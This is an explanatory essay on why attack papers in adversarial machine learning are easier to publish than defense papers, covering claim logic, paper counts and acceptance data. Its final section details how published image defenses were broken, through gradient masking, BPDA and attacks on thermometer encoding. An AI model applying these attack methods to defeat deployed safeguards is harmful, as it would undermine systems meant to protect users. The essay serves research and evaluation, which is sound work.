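# Why attack papers are easier to publish than defense papers in adversarial machine learning

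## What an attack paper and a defense paper each have to show

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how trained models fail when someone tries to make them fail. The field is best known for adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets them wrong, usually in a way a person would not notice or mind. Research on fooling classifiers goes back at least to 2004, and much of the later work builds on *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which described adversarial examples for deep neural networks.

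An attack paper mainly finds, shows or improves a way of making a model fail or leak information. A defense paper mainly tries to prevent, detect, reduce or rule out such failures. Many researchers think attack papers are easier to publish, and the usual explanation is that the two kinds of paper make logically different claims. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, writes that defensive claims are "implicitly universal", whereas attack claims "need only be existential". A universal claim covers every case in a set, while an existential claim is that at least one case exists. This explanation is mostly right, but a very small image classifier is enough to show where it needs qualification.

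### A classifier that tells 3s from 7s

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained logistic regression, one of the simplest models, to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so the model receives 784 numbers, each between 0 (no ink) and 1 (full ink). It multiplies each pixel by its own weight, adds up the products and a constant, and gives one answer if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. It got 1.6% of ordinary test images wrong.

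An attacker who knows the weights and may shift every pixel by up to 0.25 does best by adding 0.25 wherever more ink would push the total towards the wrong answer and subtracting 0.25 wherever less ink would. Each shift has little effect alone, but all 784 push the total in the same direction. The error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, on digits that people can still read easily. For a neural network, the attacker chooses the shifts using the gradient, which gives the direction in which changing each pixel most increases the model's error. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method. The shifts can be far smaller on photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, with shifts of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

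The threat model is the set of assumptions about what the attacker knows, wants and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats it as part of the defense itself. The attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one. The makers of a malware filter, for example, worry much more about malicious files that pass as harmless than about the reverse. The perturbation bound, written ε, limits how much the attacker may change the input, so it requires a way to measure the size of a change. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three usual measures. L0 counts the altered pixels, L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. The bound of 0.25 above is an L∞ bound.

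A white-box attacker sees the model's internals. A black-box attacker does not, but may be able to send queries and read the answers. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defense should assume the attacker knows how it works, a principle they take from cryptography, where only the key is secret and the method is not. A defense therefore has to be tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed for that particular defense, because running older attacks with their default settings is not enough.

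To break a defense, an attack must also stay within the defense's threat model. If a defense is claimed to resist L2 changes of up to 1.5, an attacker who fools it with a larger L2 change that is small in L∞ has found something useful, but has not broken the defense.

### The two claims, written out

Let f be the classifier, x an image, y its correct label and δ a change to the image. The attacker claims:

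there is some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε such that f(x + δ) ≠ y.

The defender claims:

for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, f(x + δ) = y.

For a given image, each claim is the negation of the other, but they take different evidence to establish. An attacker can publish δ, and anyone who has the model can check it in a single run. The defender has nothing equivalent to publish and has to show that no attack works, which is why Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal".

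In practice both sides test many images and dispute the robust accuracy, which is the share of test images for which the defender's claim holds. Few defenders claim 100%, so a defense paper's claim covers every change δ but usually not every image. One fooled image therefore does not refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy. The attacker needs a working δ for more than half of the images. In his slides *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini gives a rough comparison that he credits to David Evans. A cryptographic scheme that should hold attackers to a success rate of 2⁻¹²⁸ counts as broken at 2⁻¹²⁷. In systems security the corresponding figures are 2⁻³² and 2⁻²⁰. In machine learning they are 2⁻¹ and 2⁰, which means that attacks succeed half the time against a respectable defense and every time against one that people call broken.

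Any attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Suppose an attack tries each test image and fails on 40% of them. Some of those images may have a harmful δ that the attack missed, so robust accuracy is at most 40%, and a better attack can only lower that bound. A proof gives a lower bound, but Carlini and Wagner describe proofs as much harder to carry out in practice.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put the same point in terms of loss, the number that measures how wrong a model's output is. The quantity of interest, which they call adversarial risk, is

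L(θ) = E [ max over x′ within ε of x of loss(f(x′), y) ],

where θ stands for the model's parameters and E for the average over the data. Nobody can compute the maximum for a large network, so researchers substitute whatever x′ their attack happens to find, and the result can never exceed the true maximum. An ordinary test score is unbiased: it may come out too high or too low, and more test data brings it closer to the truth. A score under attack leans in one direction, towards making the model look safer, and more test images do nothing to correct that. The gap can be very wide. One image defense in their study went from 75% accuracy to zero when they used a stronger attack.

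In the digit experiments, the sign attack is exactly the worst case for logistic regression, so the model's accuracy under that attack, about 1%, is its robust accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked a neural network on MNIST and fooled it on 89.4% of the images. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 10.6%, but the result doesn't show how much lower it is. They then trained a network on adversarial examples, and its error under the attack fell to 17.9%. That network's robust accuracy is at most 82.1% and probably lower. Goodfellow and Papernot reported in a 2017 blog post, *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, that slower attacks, which take many small steps, usually fool models trained against a one-step attack.

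Researchers rank attacks by how far each one lowers a model's accuracy. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) scores each attack by how far its result is from the lowest accuracy that any of them found. That lowest accuracy is still only an upper bound on the model's true accuracy under attack.

### Why the defender cannot simply check

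Checking every allowed change to an image is infeasible. Even if each pixel could only be darkened by 0.25, left alone or lightened by 0.25, a 784-pixel image would have 3⁷⁸⁴ candidates, or about 10³⁷⁴. A computer that checked a billion candidates a second would need about 10³⁶⁵ seconds. (A pixel that is already fully black or white can move in only one direction, so an image of pure black and white has 2⁷⁸⁴ candidates, about 10²³⁶, which is still too many to check.) The real set is larger because the threat model also allows every shift in between.

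Sampling seems more promising. Suppose we draw 3,000 candidates at random and none fools the model. Medical researchers use the rule of three in this situation, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* applies it to drug trials. If an event does not occur in n trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, which comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p. Here the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%.

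But that rate is for random changes, and the attacker does not choose at random. If the defense fails on 0.1% of 10³⁷⁴ candidate changes, 10³⁷¹ of them work for the attacker.

For the linear classifier, the average case and the worst case can be very far apart. Suppose for simplicity that all 784 weights have the same size, and that an attacker could flip a particular digit with a third of the maximum push. The sign attack flips it easily. In a random candidate the shifts mostly cancel out, and the typical push is only about one thirty-fourth of the maximum. By a standard estimate for sums of random terms, the chance that a random candidate flips the digit is roughly one in 10³⁰, yet more than 10³⁴⁰ of the candidates do flip it. Three thousand random trials without a flip are no evidence about whether those candidates exist, and neither would three trillion be. *Intriguing properties of neural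 networks* conjectured that adversarial inputs to deep networks might similarly be so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, and still lie close to virtually every image in it.

So the defender has to search by running an attack. Carlini's slides show how this changes the evaluation in one line of code. An ordinary evaluation runs the model on the test images, while an adversarial evaluation runs it on the images that an attack A generates from the test images and the model. The result depends on A, and in a defense paper the defender picks and tunes A while hoping it will fail.

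### Whether the asymmetry is built in

Goodfellow and Papernot gave two reasons why defending is hard. First, finding an adversarial example means solving an optimization problem that, for neural networks, is non-linear and non-convex. Researchers have no good mathematical tools for describing the solutions to such problems, so it is very hard to argue that a defense rules out a set of them. Second, a defended model has to produce good outputs for every possible input, while most models work well on only a small part of the inputs they might receive.

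A thought experiment in the same post shows how a defense can defeat an attack without removing any adversarial examples. Many attacks follow the model's gradient. In the thought experiment, the model reports only its top answer ("airplane") and hides the probabilities. Tiny changes to the image then don't change the output, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. But every image that fooled the model before still fools it. The attacker can train a similar model that does have a gradient, find adversarial examples for that model, and try them on the original, where they very often work.

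The missing theory is the more important of the two reasons. Cryptographers also make universal claims, yet Goodfellow and Papernot say that in cryptography the defender seems to have the advantage, given reasonable assumptions. They say something similar of differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits what a computation can expose about any one person, whatever the attacker knows. A universal claim is hard to support by testing but may be quite manageable with a proof. The asymmetry therefore reflects the current state of knowledge and could change. In 2017 they left open whether defending against adversarial examples was hopeless in principle or whether an optimal strategy would favor the defender.

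### What an observation can refute

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, starts from the familiar point that people can observe a system to be insecure but can never observe it to be secure, since it may have a flaw that nobody has found. He concludes that no observation can refute the claim that a system is insecure, or that some measure is necessary for security. One successful attack, however, refutes the claim that a protection is sufficient. His example is a password of six lowercase letters, which he had used at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That record does not refute the claim that someone will guess the password, because the claim sets no date. In his view, security advice piles up because new attacks can justify adding a measure, but no observation can justify dropping one.

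By this standard, a defense paper's claim that its method suffices is respectable but vulnerable, because anyone with a better attack can prove it wrong. An attack paper that publishes its perturbation δ has already verified its claim. The looser prediction that a given defense will eventually be broken, made without showing an attack, can't be refuted.

Herley's argument relies on an open future and an unspecified attacker, and a precise threat model removes much of both. "No L∞ change of up to 0.25 alters this model's answer on this image" is a mathematical statement that is already true or false, and a proof could settle it. This is one reason Carlini and colleagues demand a stated threat model. They argue that without one, a defense proposal is often either impossible or trivial to falsify. An attacker may still violate the threat model's assumptions, and a proof about small pixel changes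 offers no protection against one who rotates the image.

*Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims should evolve through counterexamples, as Karl Popper thought scientific theories must and Imre Lakatos thought even mathematical theorems do. On that view, a defense that falls to a good attack has still contributed something to the field.

### When an attack paper claims more than existence

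One fooled image is rarely enough for a paper any more. Most attack papers propose a method, and claiming that a method works in general goes well beyond claiming that "some δ exists". Carlini and Wagner reported that their three attacks found adversarial examples for 100% of the images they tried on networks protected by one defense, and that the attacks were often much more effective than earlier algorithms and "never worse". The 100% is a success rate over a sample. "Never worse" is a comparison over a range of models and data, and if it is read as covering models they had not tested, a single contrary case would refute it.

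Carlini and colleagues later warned that no attack is strongest in every setting, since each one makes assumptions about the model and may do badly where those assumptions fail. The contrast between existential and universal claims is therefore sharpest for a paper that breaks one named defense under that defense's own threat model, and weaker for one that offers a new general-purpose attack. A general-purpose attack paper needs fair baselines and varied targets, and it can be wrong in ways that checking its individual adversarial examples would not uncover.

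### Three meanings of "easier to publish"

"Easier to publish" can mean that attack papers take less work to produce, that reviewers are more likely to accept them, or that their claims are more likely to hold up after publication. The evidence for each is different.

According to Zhang, researchers can extract a neural network's secrets from physical signals in a laboratory with off-the-shelf equipment, whereas an effective defense may require redesigned hardware. But attacks can also take a lot of work. Carlini and colleagues mention a team that attacked defenses from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, and spent five times as long re-implementing the defenses as evaluating them.

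Zhang argues that one new failure often makes an attack paper novel enough to be accepted, while reviewers expect a defense to work across models and datasets and against adaptive attackers, without much loss of accuracy or speed. This claim about reviewers is plausible, but testing it directly would require records of the papers they rejected.

The difference between the two claims most directly affects whether a paper's result holds up. A published δ keeps fooling the model it was made for, while a defense supported only by failed attacks could still be broken by a later one. A defense paper can take little work to write, pass review on weak tests, and then turn out to be wrong. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that other researchers quickly show most proposed defenses to be incorrect. Some of the defenses they meant had already appeared at ICLR, so getting accepted was not the main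 difficulty for those papers.

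## Counting the papers: does the literature lean towards attacks?

If attack papers are easier to publish, there should be more of them in print. They outnumber defense papers in most counts, but the margin varies a lot with the sample. A count of published papers also leaves out rejected ones.

The field is too large for anyone to sort by hand. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark of whether AI systems can break published defenses, used an automatic filter to find just over 10,000 papers on the preprint server arXiv that were potentially related to adversarial examples. Work on language models has grown quickly too. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) draws on 932 papers about attacks on these models and related safety work, from the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2026. The counts that separate attacks from defenses cover far fewer papers.

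### The count from review papers

Zhang made the largest of these counts, using the bibliographies of 16 "systematization of knowledge" papers (SoKs), which are reviews that organize and assess existing work on one security topic. Zhang labelled each cited paper by hand as attack, defense or other, according to its main contribution. Zhang usually chose the label from the paper's title and the review's description of it, and checked the abstract in unclear cases. The "other" group, which Zhang left out of the analysis, contained surveys, benchmarks, datasets, and papers that combined attack and defense with neither dominating. After removing duplicates, Zhang had 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, or 1.24 attack papers for every defense paper.

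Zhang then added ordinary surveys on subjects such as deepfakes, speech recognition and machine unlearning (making a model forget particular training data). Zhang calculated an attack-to-defense ratio for 15 surveys. The ratios ranged from 0.31 to 5.13, with a mean of 2.15.

Part of the difference between 2.15 and 1.24 comes from the arithmetic. Zhang pooled the papers to get 1.24 and averaged one ratio per survey to get 2.15, and averaging ratios overstates the side in the numerator. Suppose one survey cites 40 attack papers and 10 defense papers, and another cites 10 attack papers and 40 defense papers. Together they cite 50 of each, yet their ratios of 4 and 0.25 average 2.13. If we pool the 15 surveys instead, they cite 627 attack papers and 374 defense papers, a ratio of 1.68 (counting any duplicates). The median survey has a ratio of 1.81.

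Zhang's text and tables also differ in small ways that don't change the direction of the result. The text gives the number of further surveys as 21, but the table lists 24, because three of them have only a defense count. A survey of machine unlearning has both counts, 14 attacks and 68 defenses, but no ratio, and including it would lower the mean ratio from 2.15 to about 2.03. The number of SoKs that cite more attacks than defenses is 11 of 16 in the text but 12 in the table.

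### How much depends on the choice of reviews

Before Zhang removed duplicates, the 16 SoKs cited 787 attack papers and 563 defense papers, a ratio of 1.40. Duplicates made up 18% of the attack entries but only 8% of the defense entries, so the reviews repeated each other's attack citations more often than their defense citations. Well-known attacks may be useful background for a review on almost any topic.

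Two reviews greatly affect the ratio of attack papers to defense papers, which is 1.40 before removing duplicates. Suya and colleagues' review of black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and 5 defense papers. Without it, the ratio falls to 1.10. Li, Xie and Li's review of certified robustness, which covers defenses that come with a proof, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defense papers. Without that review, the ratio rises to 1.92. Without either review, it is 1.51.

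Zhang notices that the reviews with the most defense papers are mostly about defensive methods, and reasonably concludes that they don't show defenses to be equally prominent in the field. The same caution applies to the five most attack-heavy reviews. By Zhang's account, each covers a particular class of attack, and we would expect a review of black-box attacks, for example, to cite many attack papers.

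Surveys of membership inference (deciding whether a given item was in a model's training data) show the problem clearly. Hongsheng Hu and colleagues surveyed the attacks and cited 64 attack papers and 35 defense papers. Li Hu and colleagues surveyed defenses against the same attacks and cited 17 attack papers and 54 defense papers. The balance can differ even between surveys with the same stated scope. Zhang's table includes two 2026 surveys of jailbreaking (getting a language model to do what its safety training should prevent). Both have "attacks" and "defenses" in their titles. Knowlton and colleagues cited 25 attack papers and 31 defense papers, while Hakim and colleagues cited 41 and 8.

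The ratio of attack to defense papers also depends on how the papers are labeled. One SoK covers techniques that people can use to stop facial recognition systems from identifying them. Zhang counts these as attacks because they defeat a machine learning system, so the SoK contributes 48 attack papers and 13 defense papers. Someone who alters their photos to avoid being tracked would probably call that a defense. Swapping the labels for this SoK alone would lower the overall ratio from 1.40 to 1.26. Zhang does not report how often independent annotators agreed on a label.

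Even allowing for all of this, the literature leans towards attacks, though how far is uncertain. Twelve of the 16 SoKs cite more attacks than defenses, as do 12 of the 16 surveys that have both counts. The median ratio of attacks to defenses among the SoKs is 1.8. Papernot and colleagues' 2018 review of security and privacy across machine learning, which isn't organized around one attack or one defense, also has a ratio of 1.8, citing 40 attack papers and 22 defense papers.

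In Zhang's data, the numbers of attack and defense papers stayed close until about 2015, began to separate around 2016, and were furthest apart in 2021. The gap narrows after 2022, but Zhang warns against drawing strong conclusions from this, since reviews take time to write and recent papers have had less chance to be cited. Zhang also acknowledges that citations in reviews reflect how their writers see the field, which may differ from what the field produces, and suggests classifying papers from a large bibliographic database instead. That method would still miss defenses that companies use but never publish.

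### Security conferences and machine learning conferences

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, and these differ far more than the overall ratio would suggest. Zhang found 189 attack papers and 90 defense papers from security venues, a ratio of 2.10. AI venues had 332 and 297, a ratio of 1.12. The figures for individual conferences are more spread out:

| Conference | Field | Attack papers per defense paper |
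|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE S&P | Security | 3.00 |
| NDSS | Security | 2.33 |
| ACM CCS | Security | 1.95 |
| ECCV | Computer vision | 17.00 |
| ICCV | Computer vision | 10.00 |
| CVPR | Computer vision | 4.64 |
| ICLR | Machine learning | 0.95 |
| ICML | Machine learning | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | Machine learning | 0.82 |
| AAAI | General AI | 0.71 |

Defense papers are the majority at all three general machine learning conferences, which weakens any simple claim that defenses are hard to publish. The two highest attack-to-defense ratios in vision are probably based on very few papers. A ratio of exactly 17.00, for example, could mean 17 attack papers and one defense paper.

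Zhang attributes the split to the norms of different research communities. That may be right, but the choice of reviews could also explain some of it. The certified robustness review accounts for up to 162 of the 518 defense papers, and researchers in that area publish heavily at ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR. The black-box attack review probably raises the count of attack papers at the vision conferences in a similar way. Zhang has released the labelled data, so anyone could recompute the venue split without those two reviews.

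Backdoors are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model. Counts of papers on backdoor defenses give some independent support for the idea that defense researchers favor AI conferences. For 2022, *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (2025) lists 3 such papers at the four security conferences and 21 at five AI conferences, including 4 at CVPR. But AI conferences publish many more papers overall, and the list includes no attacks for comparison.

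### A complete count of four conferences

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, avoided the problem of relying on citations by going through all 1,549 papers in the proceedings of the four security conferences in the table from 2019 to 2021. They picked 131 candidates and kept the 88 that studied attacks on machine learning or defenses against them. Two authors read each paper independently and then compared their answers.

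Their full table has 64 attack papers and 24 defense papers, a ratio of 2.67. (They give the attack share as 72% in the main text and 75% in an appendix, while 64 out of 88 is 73%.) The ratio changes sharply from year to year because the numbers are small:

| Year | Attack papers | Defense papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 16 | 7 | 2.3 |
| 2020 | 21 | 3 | 7.0 |
| 2021 | 27 | 14 | 1.9 |

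Six of the 64 are attack papers only in a loose sense. Each mainly presents a machine learning tool for some other job, such as detecting phishing pages, and also tests the tool against attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues discuss one of them, on a system called SIGL, among the defenses. Without these six papers the ratio is 2.4, and if all six count as defenses it is 1.9. The selection also excludes federated learning, in which many devices train a model together, so it omits some work on defending such systems against malicious participants.

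The best-supported finding in the counts is that security conferences published roughly two or three attack papers for each defense paper in those years, whichever way we treat the borderline papers. Zhang's ratios for the same four conferences, from 1.95 to 3.50, are similar, though they come from a different method.

### Newer areas

The balance in newer areas is less clear. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 400 attack papers and more than 200 defense papers on language models from 2023 to 2025. These round numbers suggest about two attack papers for every defense paper, but they are too imprecise to give an exact ratio.

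*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) counts 58 attack records and 61 defense records, up to August 15, 2026, in research on robots and other physical systems controlled by large general-purpose models. The records that fit the topic most closely comprise 50 attacks and 36 defenses, a ratio of 1.39. Most of the remaining defenses come from neighboring subjects such as autonomous driving, where the survey includes 22 defenses and only 3 attacks. The survey can therefore support either a modest attack majority or a slight defense majority, depending on which records are counted. Liu and colleagues add that paper counts measure how much attention researchers give a subject and are weak evidence of how likely real attacks are.

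### Why published counts can't give acceptance rates

The number of published papers of one kind is the number submitted multiplied by the share accepted. For the two kinds together, this gives:

published attacks / published defenses = (submitted attacks / submitted defenses) × (attack acceptance rate / defense acceptance rate).

Zhang and Apruzzese and colleagues measured the left-hand side. Many different combinations on the right would produce the same result. Suppose the 64 attack papers and 24 defense papers at the security conferences came from 550 submissions, an invented number that makes the overall acceptance rate 16%. That is a realistic rate for such a conference: Okhravi and Pöpper (2025), in *NDSS'25 Statistics*, report 211 accepted papers from 1,311 valid submissions. The published counts would fit any of these cases:

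| Attack papers submitted | Defense papers submitted | Attack acceptance rate | Defense acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 150 | 16% | 16% |
| 275 | 275 | 23% | 9% |
| 450 | 100 | 14% | 24% |

In the first case, reviewers treat both kinds alike, and researchers write more attack papers. In the second, attack papers are more than twice as likely to be accepted. In the third, reviewers accept defense papers more readily, but the proceedings still contain far more attack papers. The defense majorities at ICML and NeurIPS could likewise mean that reviewers there readily accept defense papers, or only that those conferences receive a lot of them.

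Resubmission makes the counts even less informative about reviewers. Authors often send a rejected paper to another conference, and a paper accepted on its fourth attempt counts the same as one accepted on its first. If defense papers typically needed more attempts, authors would say they were harder to publish, but the counts might hardly show it.

### What the acceptance data show

No one appears to have published separate acceptance rates for attack papers and defense papers. Program chairs' reports tend to divide submissions in other ways. Okhravi and Pöpper, for instance, report acceptance rates of 20.3% for the summer deadline and 14.5% for the fall deadline.

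The question is easier to answer for ICLR because it posts submissions, reviews and decisions on a public site called OpenReview, even for rejected papers. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2021) grouped the 2,558 submissions to ICLR 2020 into 99 topics, using the words in their titles, abstracts and keywords. "Black-Box Adversarial Attacks" had the highest acceptance rate, at 53.33%, compared with 26.5% for the whole conference. Adversarial machine learning in general ranked 31st.

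This is the closest thing to direct evidence that reviewers like attack papers, and it is weak. The topic could include defenses against black-box attacks, and Wang and colleagues did not report a matching rate for defenses. The topic may also be very small. A rate of 53.33% almost certainly means that 8 of 15 papers were accepted, or a multiple of that, such as 16 of 30. If it was 8 of 15, a topic with no real advantage would do that well about one time in 40, so among 99 topics of that size we would expect two or three to do so by luck. With 30 papers, luck would be a much less convincing explanation.

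Other analyses of ICLR group attack and defense papers together. *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* (2020) breaks down acceptance by topic, but its "adversarial ML" label covers any paper that contains a phrase such as "adversarial attack", "adversarial training" or "certified robust". Its earlier version, *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020), uses essentially the same list of phrases.

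More recent keyword figures point in the opposite direction to the 2020 result. BestHub's *Why Do Papers with a '?' in the Title*, a reposted blog article and so not a strong source, reports that ICLR accepted 16.9% of submissions matching "adversarial" in 2023. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2023 statistics* puts the rate for all submissions that year at 31.8%. For 2026, BestHub gives 16.3% for "security", 13.5% for "backdoor" and 10.8% for "poison" (tampering with training data), against 27.4% overall. These words all appear in both attack and defense papers, and "adversarial" also appears in work on generative adversarial networks, a type of image generator unrelated to security. If the figures are right, though, ICLR has recently been a hard place to publish security work of any kind, including attacks.

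Withdrawals complicate these rates too. ICLR's retrospective on its 2026 reviews reports 5,355 accepted papers. That is 27.4% of the 19,525 valid submissions but 39% of the 13,763 that reached a decision, since authors withdrew more than 5,000 papers. If one kind of paper was withdrawn more often after bad reviews, including or excluding withdrawals could change which kind has the higher acceptance rate.

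There is some indirect evidence about what reviewers reward. Apruzzese and colleagues write that people typically see attack papers as more novel, because they involve a different threat model or a new domain. They offer this to explain their count but did not test it. Wang and colleagues examined whether novelty affects scores. They predicted ICLR review scores from the reviewer's confidence and how positive the review was about each of five aspects of the paper. Leaving out novelty raised the average squared error from 0.24 to 0.77, and leaving out the experiments raised it to 0.86, while leaving out motivation, related work or presentation raised it only to about 0.34.

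So if reviewers do find attacks more novel, that probably helps attack papers. The weight reviewers give to experiments might help them too, since Zhang argues that reviewers expect defenses to work in more settings than attacks. But neither analysis compares attack papers with defense papers, and a strong defense with thorough experiments could benefit just as much.

*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) uses a dataset of 36,113 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025, with abstracts, reviewer scores and decisions. Someone could use this dataset to test directly whether attack papers are accepted more often than defense papers, by labeling the adversarial machine learning papers with Zhang's definitions and comparing acceptance rates within each year. A difference could still come from the quality of the papers, but the comparison would include rejected papers. The security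 conferences, where attack papers have their clearest majority, do not publish rejected submissions, so only their organizers could run the same comparison.

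## Image defenses that were published and then broken

By 2017 researchers had proposed many ways to make image classifiers give the right answer on adversarial examples, and most of them did not work. Several groups turned to detection, which looked easier because a detector only has to flag an altered image so that the system can reject it, not classify it correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers and defeated all ten.

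They tried attackers with different amounts of knowledge. An attacker unaware of the detector could still make six of the ten much less effective than their authors had believed, by using images that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. An attacker who knew the detector's parameters beat all ten by searching for a change that fooled the classifier and the detector together. Even without the parameters, an attacker could beat all ten with images made to fool a substitute trained on different data.

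Carlini and Wagner counted a detector as beaten when it did no better than a coin toss, catching half of the adversarial images while rejecting half of the ordinary ones. They also measured how much each detector increased the size of the changes an attacker had to make. Five of the ten detectors caused no increase on either MNIST or CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs of ten kinds of object. The most resistant one forced the changes to be 85% larger on MNIST and 95% larger on CIFAR-10. The increase on CIFAR-10 gives less protection than it seems to, because the changes needed there start out about a tenth as large as those on MNIST.

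Defense papers at the time often used weak attacks, such as the one-step sign attack, whose images are easy to detect. A detector can learn to recognize images from one attack and still miss other adversarial examples.

### How a defense can hide the gradient

The stronger attacks follow the gradient in many small steps, so they fail if the gradient is missing or misleading. Researchers call this gradient masking. In Goodfellow and Papernot's thought experiment, for example, the model reports only its top answer.

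Suppose a defense is meant to remove small changes by rounding every pixel to the nearest tenth before passing the image to the classifier. Suppose also that the classifier's error rises by 3 for each unit of brightness it receives from a pixel whose original value is 0.62. The defense rounds 0.61, 0.62 and 0.63 to 0.6, so a tiny change to the pixel has no effect on the error. The computed gradient is therefore zero instead of 3, and an attack that relies on the gradient leaves the pixel unchanged. Anyone evaluating the defense with this attack would count the image as safe.

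The attacker can get around this because rounding hardly changes the image. Over any distance larger than a tenth, the rounded value rises about as fast as the original. So the attacker runs the real defense forwards, including the rounding, to see what the classifier does with the image. When computing the gradient, which means working backwards from the error to the pixels, the attacker leaves the rounding out. If g is the rounding step and f is the classifier, the approximation is:

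gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at the point g(x).

For our pixel this gives a slope of 3 instead of zero, so the attacker makes the pixel brighter. With steps of 0.02, the first step takes it to 0.64, which still rounds to 0.6, so the error doesn't change. The second takes it to 0.66, which rounds to 0.7, and the error jumps by 0.3.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced this technique as Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). If the troublesome part of a defense changes its input too much to leave out, the attacker replaces it with a smooth approximation, but only on the backward pass. Using the approximation on both the forward and backward passes was many times less effective against one defense and useless against another, presumably because the attacker is then attacking a different model.

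Randomness can also hide the gradient. If a defense resizes every image by a random amount, a gradient computed for one size may be wrong for the next, so the attacker has to average over many random draws. A defense that passes the image through a long chain of computations can make gradients too small or too large to be useful.

### Thermometer encoding, claimed and corrected

The defenses that Athalye and colleagues broke included thermometer encoding, by Buckman, Roy, Raffel and Goodfellow. Goodfellow had helped to devise the sign attack, so inexperience does not explain the failure. He had argued in 2014 that adversarial examples exist because neural networks behave in a largely linear way, and thermometer encoding was meant to disrupt that linearity.

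Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, entry k is 1 if the value is greater than k/10 and 0 otherwise, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Because the entries jump from 0 to 1, ordinary gradient attacks can't be run on them directly, so the defenders built their own attack for encoded images. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ bound of 0.031 (8 of the 256 brightness levels), they reported 50% accuracy for the encoding alone and 80% when they also trained the network on adversarial examples from their attack.

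They had also tried a black-box attack, using images made to fool a different model, and it brought the 80% down to 67%. Their white-box attack did worse, so it was probably not working properly, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can and more.

Athalye and colleagues replaced each entry, for the gradient computation only, with the amount by which the pixel exceeds that entry's threshold, or zero if it doesn't. For a pixel of 0.66 the entries become

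0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06, 0, 0, 0, 0.

Rounding each entry of the smooth version up to a whole number gives back 1111110000, so the smooth version follows the original closely. But its first six entries now rise steadily as the pixel gets brighter, so the attacker can add up their effects on the classifier's error to find which way to move the pixel.

| Model on CIFAR-10, L∞ bound 0.031 | Accuracy the defenders reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
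|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

Even at half the bound, a network with the encoding alone kept only 1% accuracy, no measurable improvement on an undefended network. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% in the same study, more than the two combined (second row), so adding the encoding made the model easier to fool. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the defenders training the network against their own weak attack, which left it unprepared for a stronger one.

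### The other defenses from ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues counted 13 defense papers at ICLR 2018, nine of which claimed to resist white-box attackers without offering a proof. Seven of the nine relied on hidden gradients. The attackers broke six completely and one partially, always within the threat model that the defense's authors had chosen. "Completely" means that accuracy fell to somewhere between 0% and 9%. These are three of the others for which they give figures both before and after:

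| Defense | What it does to the image | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformations | Reassembles it from patches of clean images, among other methods | over 60% | 0% |
| Randomization | Resizes and pads it at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves it towards a more probable image | 46% | 9% |

Athalye and colleagues only partly broke Defense-GAN, which uses a generative network to redraw each image before classifying it. Their attack succeeded 45% of the time. They found adversarial examples that a perfect version of the defense would have left unchanged, but the real version redraws images imperfectly, which happened to spoil many of the attacks.

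Both of the defenses that held up used forms of adversarial training, though one of them had claimed only 16% accuracy to begin with.

In several cases the defenders had considered a stronger attack and dismissed it. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* called an attack covering a wide range of random choices "computationally impossible", but averaging the gradient over those choices broke the defense. *PixelDefend* ruled out attacks on the whole system because the gradients would vanish and the attack would take too much computation. BPDA avoided both problems. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, which proposed switching off neurons at random, tested the defense only with a single-step attack. Averaging the gradient over ten random draws at each step reduced its accuracy to 0%.

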